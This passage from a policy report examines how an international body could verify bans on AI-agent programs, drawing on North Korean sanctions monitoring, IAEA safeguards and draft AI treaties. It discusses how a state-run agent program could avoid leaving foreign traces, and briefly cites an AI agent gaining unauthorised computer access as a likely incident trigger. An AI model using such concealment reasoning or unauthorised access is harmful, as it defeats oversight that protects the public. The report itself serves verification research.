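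The panel had up to eight members, including nationals of China and Russia. It could not search premises or order anyone to produce records. It gathered information from member states, companies that had been attacked, blockchain analysts and public sources. It also wrote to governments and firms, some of which did not reply.

In 2019 the panel reported that North Korea had obtained up to $2 billion through attacks on banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The panel was then investigating at least 35 reported attacks in 17 countries. In March 2024 it reported that it was investigating 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. It also reported one member state's estimate that North Korea had more than 3,000 IT workers abroad and about 1,000 at home, who together earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. These workers took remote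 jobs with foreign companies under false identities.

The figures for theft rest on better evidence than those for wages. A robbed exchange knows how much it lost, and the public ledger shows where the coins went next. Investigators still rely on forensic evidence from the victims and on intelligence to connect an address on the ledger with North Korea. Wages arrive in thousands of small payments from many employers who do not know whom they have hired. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* puts these wages at $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024. That range overlaps the panel's, and in both the upper figure is more than twice the lower one.

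### The veto and the successor

The panel needed the Security Council to renew its mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while 13 members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the panel had lost its objectivity and that the Council should put an expiry date on the sanctions themselves. The panel had been examining reports that North Korea was supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April (Security Council Report, *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

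Eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The MSMT argued there that the veto had left the world without an effective international way to monitor the sanctions and had undermined a system that Russia used to support.

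The second report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), covers cyber theft and IT workers from January 2024 to September 2025. It estimates that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 total came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February. The 2024 estimate includes only thefts that the member governments could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty, so the true total may be higher. The US State Department has since said that North Korea stole another $400 million in the three months after the report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

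The MSMT used information from its member governments, private companies and public sources. It thanks six companies by name, including the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Upwork matters most for a verifier because it shows that a platform can help an international investigation expose a covert state program, although the MSMT does not describe what Upwork supplied. A platform that had hosted false identities would have its own reason to help, since its paying customers had hired sanctioned workers.

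The investigators also counted between 1,000 and 1,500 North Korean IT workers in China and found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money, though a list later in the report names 18. The report credits much of this information to unnamed member governments, which did not publish their evidence. Nothing suggests that Chinese banks or officials supplied it, so the most detailed findings about records behind a closed border probably came from intelligence work.

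Since 2023, MSMT members have several times given Chinese authorities the names, photographs and bank account details of people allegedly helping North Korea. According to the report, China did not indicate that it had acted on this information. The Chinese government could have checked these accounts in its own banks within days. An AI verifier that sent Beijing or Moscow a list of suspicious accounts might also get no sign that the government had acted, and it would have revealed what it knew to a possible violator.

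*Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, credits the MSMT's report with bringing together scattered findings, identifying front companies and giving a more concrete idea of the scale. This work is useful, but the MSMT has less authority than the panel had. Its members are the United States and its allies and partners, and North Korea's UN mission called it "recklessly formed" outside the UN system, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The MSMT had published two reports by May 2026, 19 months after it was founded, whereas the panel reported twice a year.

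The old panel had the opposite weakness. Its Chinese and Russian experts made its findings harder to dismiss as Western propaganda, but also gave their governments a way to press for changes. In 2018 the panel amended a report after Russian objections, and the United States then blocked the Council from publishing the altered version. An AI verifier would face the same trade-off, because any major power could end it if they all had to renew its mandate, but they could ignore its conclusions if they were left out.

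### Detection did not stop the thefts

North Korea remained on the FATF's black list throughout this period, and dozens of investigators followed its money. Even so, according to the MSMT, the country had probably converted everything it stole from Bybit into ordinary currency by September 2025, about seven months after the theft. It moved the money through many services and several countries, and relied heavily on brokers in China. One Hong Kong broker had helped cash out more than $100 million by April.

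Some attempts failed. In March 2024, people whom the MSMT believes were probably North Korean IT workers took about $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables. They struggled to move such a large sum quickly, talked with the network's founder and returned it the next day. The outcome seems to have differed from Bybit more because of the thieves' preparation than because of the investigators' skill.

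For a sanctions monitor, tracing a theft without being able to stop it is still a partial success, since governments can warn other companies and freeze what remains. A verifier instead needs to establish that a breach happened, and the Bybit investigation served that purpose very well. The company announced the theft within hours, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days later. No other evidence in this report about a covert state program came so quickly.

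Trade with China softened the consequences of exposure for North Korea. That trade returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2025, according to media reports cited in Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A state with one powerful partner can withstand exposure, and the same would be true of a state that had a major power's help in breaking an AI agreement.

### An AI program need not earn money abroad

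Investigators saw North Korea's programs because the programs existed to bring in foreign money. Each theft had a victim outside the country who noticed the loss. Each IT worker needed a foreign employer, an account on a foreign platform and a way to get paid. Stolen cryptocurrency was of little use until somebody exchanged it for spendable money. At every stage, North Korea had to deal with people who kept records and were beyond its control.

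The program in version B does not need such people. It steals nothing from foreigners, sells them nothing and pays its suppliers in local currency, so no money changes hands outside the country. Agents that write software or analyse documents for a ministry can run entirely on domestic servers with a domestic model.

Such a program may still need some things from abroad, and a verifier could watch for them:

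- Advanced chips, if the country cannot make enough. The purchases may take place years before the program starts, however, and chips that are already in the country leave no new payment records.
- Answers from foreign models, as in the case that Anthropic described. This need shrinks as domestic models improve.
- Access to foreign targets, if the agents are meant to hack, spread propaganda or collect information. Their victims may then notice them, as Bybit did.

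The last case offers the best chance of detection, because a state that uses banned agents against other countries will eventually leave traces on foreign systems. There will be no such traces if the state uses them for its own research, although automated research may be what its rivals fear most.

North Korea also offers some evidence that outsiders can learn about work that stays inside a country. The MSMT describes which military and party offices control the hacking units and names a university that supplies recruits. An unnamed member government provided that detail, presumably through its intelligence services. Governments had watched these units for years because of their attacks. They would have had less reason to study a unit that never accessed a foreign computer.

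North Korea is a misleading sample because the record contains programs that foreigners noticed, and there is no way to tell from it how many others stayed hidden. The Bybit case is evidence that covert programs get caught when they depend on the outside world, but a verifier could easily overgeneralize from it to programs that do not.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of compliance when a banned program would leave few traces abroad. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is running a banned program, and that its search never raises a false alarm. If the program would leave a detectable foreign trace nine times out of ten, as one that depends on foreign income might, an empty search reduces the chance to about 2 per cent. If the program operates domestically and would leave a trace only one time in ten, an empty search reduces it to about 18 per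 cent, so a rival deciding whether to keep its own side of the agreement would learn almost nothing. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast holds for similar numbers.

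## A verifier fed by its member states: nuclear safeguards and draft AI treaties

When a government controls every company that holds a program's records, as in version B of the invented case, outsiders depend on what other governments find out. A verifier could routinely work this way, with each member state collecting records under its own law, through its own courts, police and intelligence services, and sending the verifier its findings. The verifier would need no power over banks or platforms, but it would have to judge evidence from governments that are often rivals of the accused. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has combined such evidence with its own inspections since the early 1990s.

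### Why the IAEA may use other states' information

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country signs an agreement based on a standard text, INFCIRC/153. The country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find.

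INFCIRC/153 does not mention intelligence from other states. The IAEA relies on Article VIII of its statute, under which members should supply information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". It also argues that INFCIRC/153 makes it responsible for all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, and that it could not meet this duty by looking only at what the country declares.

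Some states read the text more narrowly. Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection, beyond the routine visits, if "information made available by the State" is inadequate. On the narrow reading, the agency may consider only that information and its inspectors' findings. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. In February 1992, the agency's 35-country board took the broader view, confirming that the agency could seek additional information and request special inspections at undeclared places.

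Article VIII leaves each government free to choose what it shares and when. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, but the United States did not brief the agency about the building until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and most of the evidence was gone, though they still found uranium particles.

### North Korea, 1992–93

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples and dated them by measuring their americium. Newly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one form of plutonium decays into it with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations in different years.

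The agency therefore had its own evidence that the declaration was wrong. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that resembled stores for nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both. The board saw the images in a closed session. North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the agency was acting on a hostile country's intelligence.

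North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with China and Libya against, to report the country to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the special inspection never took place. The inspectors had learned from foreign intelligence where the missing evidence probably was, but this did not get them access to the site.

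### Iran and the documents it could not see

In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents describing Iranian work on high explosives, uranium conversion and a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The agency could not give Iran copies of much of this material because the governments that supplied it refused permission. Iran complained that it had to answer accusations it could not examine, and the agency asked the suppliers to relent.

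In November 2011 the IAEA reported that more than ten member states had contributed information about Iran. It judged the material "overall, credible" because the technical content, the people and organisations named, and the dates agreed across the sources. The agency had also gathered its own evidence, including interviews and records of attempts to buy equipment. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

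In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Israel gave the agency material from it. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named a second warehouse, at Turquzabad. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found uranium particles, so the agency did not have to rely on Israel's account of what had been in the building. Iran gave no explanation for the particles that the agency considered credible.

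The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and Iranian officials accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of helping to bring about the attack. The finding rested on years of inspections, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors from an AI verification body would remember that an attack came the day after such a finding.

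### Russia's objection and the agency's reply

Russia's objections to the use of intelligence were strongest between 2012 and 2014, when the agency planned to base its inspections on everything it knew about a country. Russian diplomats argued that intelligence services could plant false evidence, that an accused state could not challenge sources it never saw, and that inspections would serve the interests of the countries with the best intelligence services. Iran and several developing countries shared these concerns.

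The agency's staff answered in 2014 that the plan gave them no new rights. They said they would review information from third parties, compare it with everything else they had, and give the state a chance to explain. Yukiya Amano, then director general, repeated in 2018 that the agency took no information at face value.

Its record offers some support for this. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States, the agency's most powerful member, gave it letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Agency staff compared them with genuine correspondence and found, among other errors, the signature of a minister who had left office years before. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the United States went to war, Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic.

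A government can direct the agency's scrutiny toward its enemies by sending accurate information about them and none about its friends. Checks for forgery do not detect this selection. Commercial satellite images and a duty on every member to make the same declarations reduce the bias but do not remove it.

Information can also pass improperly from inspectors to member states. The UN inspectors who worked in Iraq in the 1990s depended on national intelligence services for equipment and analysis. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Blix, who led the inspectorate that replaced them, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to supply any in return.

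### How an AI verifier could test a tip

The IAEA can check many tips because uranium leaves particles that often survive cleaning. AI programs leave no such physical trace, and log files are easy to fabricate. If a member state gave the verifier a log in which one of the shell companies' servers contacts the model endpoint day and night, the verifier would have to compare it with the cloud provider's original record, and also with the endpoint operator's own log if the operator is in a different country. The provider's and operator's records should agree closely on times and volumes, so a forger would have to alter both.

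Data holders could make later forgery harder by sending the verifier only a daily hash of their logs, which is a short code computed from the full file. The code discloses nothing useful about the logs. If a company later produces the logs, the verifier can recompute the code, and a single changed entry would give a different result. A matching code shows that nobody has altered the logs since that day, but not that they were true when the company wrote them. In version B, the government could have its companies record false entries from the start.

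The verifier has much less to test when a state can give only its conclusions, perhaps to protect a secret source or because the law forbids sharing a bank's report. The verifier could use those conclusions to decide where to look, as the IAEA did with the satellite images of North Korea, but should not base an accusation on them.

### Trade records and refused orders

Nuclear safeguards also use some commercial records. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, requires countries that adopt it to declare more than their nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought such a protocol into force. They report exports of listed nuclear equipment every three months, and an importing country must confirm a delivery if the agency asks. If it cannot, the agency has a reason to investigate. The protocol also lets inspectors visit more places, normally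 at 24 hours' notice.

In 2004, after the discovery of a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, the International Atomic Energy Agency set up a unit to study covert nuclear trade. It later began to collect suspicious purchase enquiries from manufacturers, which take part voluntarily and with their governments' agreement. If a pump maker refuses an enquiry, there is no customs record of it, but several refused enquiries to different manufacturers can show what a program is trying to build.

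Cloud companies could give an AI verifier similar information about customers they had turned away. If three providers each rejected a shell company for refusing to name its owner, the three refusals together would look suspicious, but each provider would know only about its own. There would be far more refusals than in the nuclear trade, where few firms make the relevant parts, and most customers who fail an identity check have nothing to do with AI agents.

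### The secrecy rule in paragraph 5

Governments and companies give the IAEA sensitive information partly because paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 limits what the agency may do with it. The agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information about a country to its board, to the extent necessary, and to staff who need it for their work. It may also publish summarised information on nuclear material if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

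The agency's restricted reports on Iran often leak to journalists on the day the board receives them. But the board receives an assessment, while the agency keeps the underlying files.

Scher and colleagues cite paragraph 5 as a precedent for the confidentiality clause in their draft agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence, but quote only its first sentence. The second sentence bars the agency from communicating the information to any state, which conflicts with the draft's duty to give the United States and China everything. That duty would also break the EU's conditions for sharing personal data. A closer model would let the two powers see conclusions and supporting evidence through a council, and leave the raw files with the verifier's staff.

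### Article X of the draft agreement

Under Article X, most information would come from the member states' own monitoring, including their intelligence services. An Information Consolidation division within the agreement's technical body would receive it, coordinate the members' work and set common standards. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the body its own intelligence service, a step they call unprecedented. They also think it unnecessary, because every state would already have strong reasons to watch for superintelligence. The agreement would encourage, but not require, members to look for dangerous projects in countries outside it.

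Members also promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. This language comes from the 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences, whose verification relied heavily on satellites. The draft defines national technical means more broadly, to include "cyber" and signals collection. If a member intercepts traffic between the suspected servers and the endpoint, the other side must not obstruct it, provided the interception respects the generally recognised principles of international law. Governments disagree about how those principles apply to spying on computer networks.

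It is unclear whether encryption or a closed national internet would count as deliberate concealment. Under the 1972 treaty, the ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction practices. Article X has no such exception. Read strictly, it could apply to China's filtering system, which predates any AI agreement. A Chinese negotiator would insist on an exception, and American technology companies would want one for encryption.

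The third source is people in or around a program. Article X protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations in good faith, voids secrecy contracts that would stop them, and promises asylum. These protections are the closest the article comes to covering record holders. A clerk at the cloud provider who recognised the shell company as a front could send the shell company's file to the technical body, and members would have to protect the clerk from dismissal and prosecution. The cloud provider itself would have no right or duty to report.

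### Inspections that the suspect can veto

A member with credible information could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors.

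The council must also approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, its only initial members, could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 28 years, so a better voting rule may not be enough.

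The council can also ask any country for more information before deciding on an inspection, and a member that faces a formal complaint has five days to clarify the matter. Either provision could support a request for records. The draft does not specify what an answer must contain, so a state might send the log-in history of the 400 accounts or a one-page denial.

### The records Article X leaves out

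Article X lists several kinds of information that the technical body would handle, but not the records of platforms, banks or network operators. An appendix describes eleven methods for finding AI chips, including the use of electricity data and of sales records from chip makers and distributors, which international inspectors could check by sampling. The appendix does not cover payment trails or traffic logs.

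The omission follows from the draft's focus on training and research. The draft bans clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and largely allows people to keep using existing models. The hypothetical program, which runs agents on a finished model, might not break any of its rules. If the program moved its model to one rented server with eight H100s, it would stay below the limit.

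Parts of the draft would still be hard to enforce without company records. One suggested provision would stop countries outside the agreement from renting chips or using models in member countries. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers, and somebody would have to check their files. Another provides for monitoring whether former AI researchers have taken jobs in restricted fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for each government to follow through tax and payroll records. A researcher who supposedly left the field but still receives a salary through a shell company would be worth investigating. The draft does not specify which records the monitoring would use.

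A protocol on records could fill these gaps without changing the draft's structure. Each member would promise to have the legal power to collect specified records for the agreement, to use it when the technical body asks about a named target, and to report the result within a fixed time. The Additional Protocol shows that countries will accept new duties to report trade once an existing system has failed publicly, as it did in Iraq. But countries can choose whether to adopt it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021, when inspectors most needed it.

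### Intelligence as one layer of six

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives governments a similar role but is more cautious about its value. It proposes six largely independent ways to check how countries use large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features in the chips and two on devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

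They leave the sixth layer to national agencies. Its advantages are that governments already do this work and may not need the other side's cooperation. But they call it more adversarial than the other methods, harder for third parties to verify, and of unclear effectiveness. The difficulty for third parties matters most for a treaty with many members, because an intercepted message may convince American analysts while Brazil or India has to decide whether to believe those analysts.

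Baker and colleagues also say that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. This is hard to accept for the intelligence layer, because they describe its effectiveness as unclear. It seems safer to treat intelligence as support for the other layers. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

Their study covers the use of thousands of chips over several months and deliberately excludes smaller activities. For a ban on agents, three of the six layers would therefore have little to measure, because a covert program could use a few rented servers. Verifiers would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and company records would become more important as a check on all three. Baker and colleagues also suggest, drawing on nuclear practice, that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate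 as a violation in itself. A government that withheld log-in records after a proper request would then have breached the agreement even if nobody ever proved that the program existed.

### Negotiations at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, no government had announced negotiations on an AI agreement with provisions of this kind. The closest official steps are the dialogue and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

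The two governments have since described their aims in general terms. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

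AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said after the talks that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Checking such a promise would require records from inside military command systems, which neither government has offered.

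The incident channel may eventually need some domestic record-keeping. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. As with the incident reports that American bills would require, a banned program that caused no incident would go unreported, and a government could leave out its own projects.

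Scher and colleagues propose building up to a full agreement in stages. The second stage includes secure channels between Washington and Beijing and confidential yearly disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of data centres. The two governments have announced a channel but no such disclosures. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

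The White House accord of 29 September concerns companies, not states. Signatories promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord as voluntary, with no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company's auditor reports to its board committee. The terms described in the article give no outside body, American or international, a right to customer records, payment data or traffic logs.

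A later agreement could require the auditors to answer a verifier's questions, but Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the future of their tariff truce was still undecided.
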